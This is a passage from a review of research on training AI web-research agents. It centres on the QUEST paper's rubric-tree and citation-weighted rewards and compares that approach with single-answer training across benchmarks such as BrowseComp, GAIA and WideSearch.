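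These results make a BrowseComp score hard to interpret on its own. It can reflect searching, remembered facts, copied answers and practice on similar questions, in proportions that differ between agents. Even LiveBrowseComp scores depend on the test setup. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 38.3% in Fan and colleagues' test and 48.1% in Pang and colleagues'.

### From one short answer to many sources

Someone choosing a heat pump wants several models compared, with a source for each price and an explanation when two sources disagree. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) claim that training on questions with one short answer does not generalize to such work. They argue that the agent gets no practice at combining sources into a longer response, and that a reward of either 0 or 1 doesn't show which parts of a response were good.

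Their alternative is a set of about 8,000 tasks, each with a rubric tree. The tree breaks the broad requirements for a good response into smaller ones that a program or model can check. For the heat pumps, one branch might cover prices, with separate checks for each price and its source. A response that gets most of the prices right earns most of the credit for that branch.

For tasks with checkable answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts from popular search terms, browses the web and builds the tree from what it finds. It then writes the task to fit the tree, and GPT-5 writes a program that scores responses.

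Xie and colleagues tried three ways of scoring open-ended reports. When they had a model rate each report by itself, about half the reports received nearly full marks. When they had it choose between the agent's report and a stronger model's, the agent almost always lost. Neither method gave RL much to work with. They settled on scoring both reports in detail and calculating

score = J(agent) / (J(agent) + J(reference))

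where J is a report's weighted total under the rubric. Two equally good reports give 0.5. A score of 0.5 or more earns the full reward, scores between 0.425 and 0.5 earn part of it, and lower scores earn nothing.

The reward also depends on citations:

R = 0.75 · s_rubric + 0.25 · s_fact · s_rubric

Here s_rubric is the reward from the rubric, and s_fact is the share of checked citations that support their claims. If an agent meets 80% of the requirements and 90% of its checked citations support their claims, it gets 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78. The same response without citations gets 0.6. Multiplying by s_rubric in the second term prevents an agent from earning credit for a well-sourced response to the wrong question.

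Xie and colleagues did not train a second agent on single-answer questions with everything else unchanged, so they did not test their claim directly. Their closest comparison is with Tongyi DeepResearch, which was trained on synthetic single-answer questions and uses the same 30-billion-parameter base model as one of the QUEST agents.

| Benchmark | Main demand | Tongyi DeepResearch | QUEST-30B |
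|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | One hard-to-find answer | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | One answer, fixed documents | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge and reasoning | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mind2Web 2 | Many requirements, with citations | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| WideSearch | Collecting many items | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | A report | 40.5 | 45.3 |
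| LiveResearchBench | A report | 56.3 | 74.1 |

The results fit the claim, since QUEST-30B leads on all four benchmarks that require broader collection or a report, while Tongyi DeepResearch leads on three of the other four. But the agents differ in more than their tasks. QUEST's training included over a million examples of summarizing pages and search histories, and GPT-5-mini condenses QUEST's context when the window fills up. That help could matter a great deal when an agent has to keep track of 50 items. Xie and colleagues also ran Tongyi DeepResearch themselves on the three benchmarks where it trails by the most, and it might have done better with another setup.

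The comparison also lacks scores for the base model before either kind of training, so Tongyi DeepResearch might have improved on WideSearch through single-answer training, but by less than QUEST did. The results support only the claim that single-answer training prepares an agent less well for broad research than training on broad research does, which is weaker than the claim Xie and colleagues make.

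QUEST's own data contains some evidence of transfer. Its SFT trajectories came from Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained on single-answer questions, and were good enough to teach the broader tasks. However, the agent had help: when its attempt at a checkable task fell short, Xie and colleagues showed it the scoring results and let it try again, and GPT-5.2 polished its open-ended reports.

Training on broader tasks didn't guarantee better reports either. SFT on the QUEST tasks improved most scores on checkable tasks but made the 35-billion-parameter agent's reports worse than the untrained model's. RL then improved them substantially. A two-billion-parameter version did well at finding facts but fell far behind on reports.

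Smaller models allow a second comparison, because QUEST and *Glasseek* both trained the four- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. QUEST used only SFT at these sizes, whereas *Glasseek* also used RL.

| Model size | Training | BrowseComp | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | QUEST tasks | 40.0% | 77.7% |
| 4 billion | *Glasseek* questions | 49.0% | 65.0% |
| 9 billion | QUEST tasks | 45.4% | 78.6% |
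| 9 billion | *Glasseek* questions | 61.6% | 75.7% |

Again, the agent trained on harder single-answer questions did better on BrowseComp, and the one trained on broader tasks did better on GAIA. But the projects tested their agents differently, and at nine billion parameters the GAIA scores differ by only three questions. GAIA's answers are short, so its results reflect how well an agent handles varied tasks more than how well it writes reports.

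*LiteResearcher* also supports the case for variety. Training on multi-hop questions alone gave 58.7% on GAIA and 66.3% on xbench-DeepSearch. Adding simpler but more varied questions raised the scores to 66.8% and 71.0%, though part of the gain may have come from having more data.

The strongest evidence against Xie and colleagues' claim is *Glasseek*'s gain on Seal-0, from 28.8% to 50.0%. Each training question had one answer, yet the agent became much better at dealing with conflicting sources. WebSailor's strong results on SimpleQA likewise show that training on hard questions can also help with easy ones. Both tests require only short answers, so they don't show whether the same training would help an agent decide what belongs in a report.
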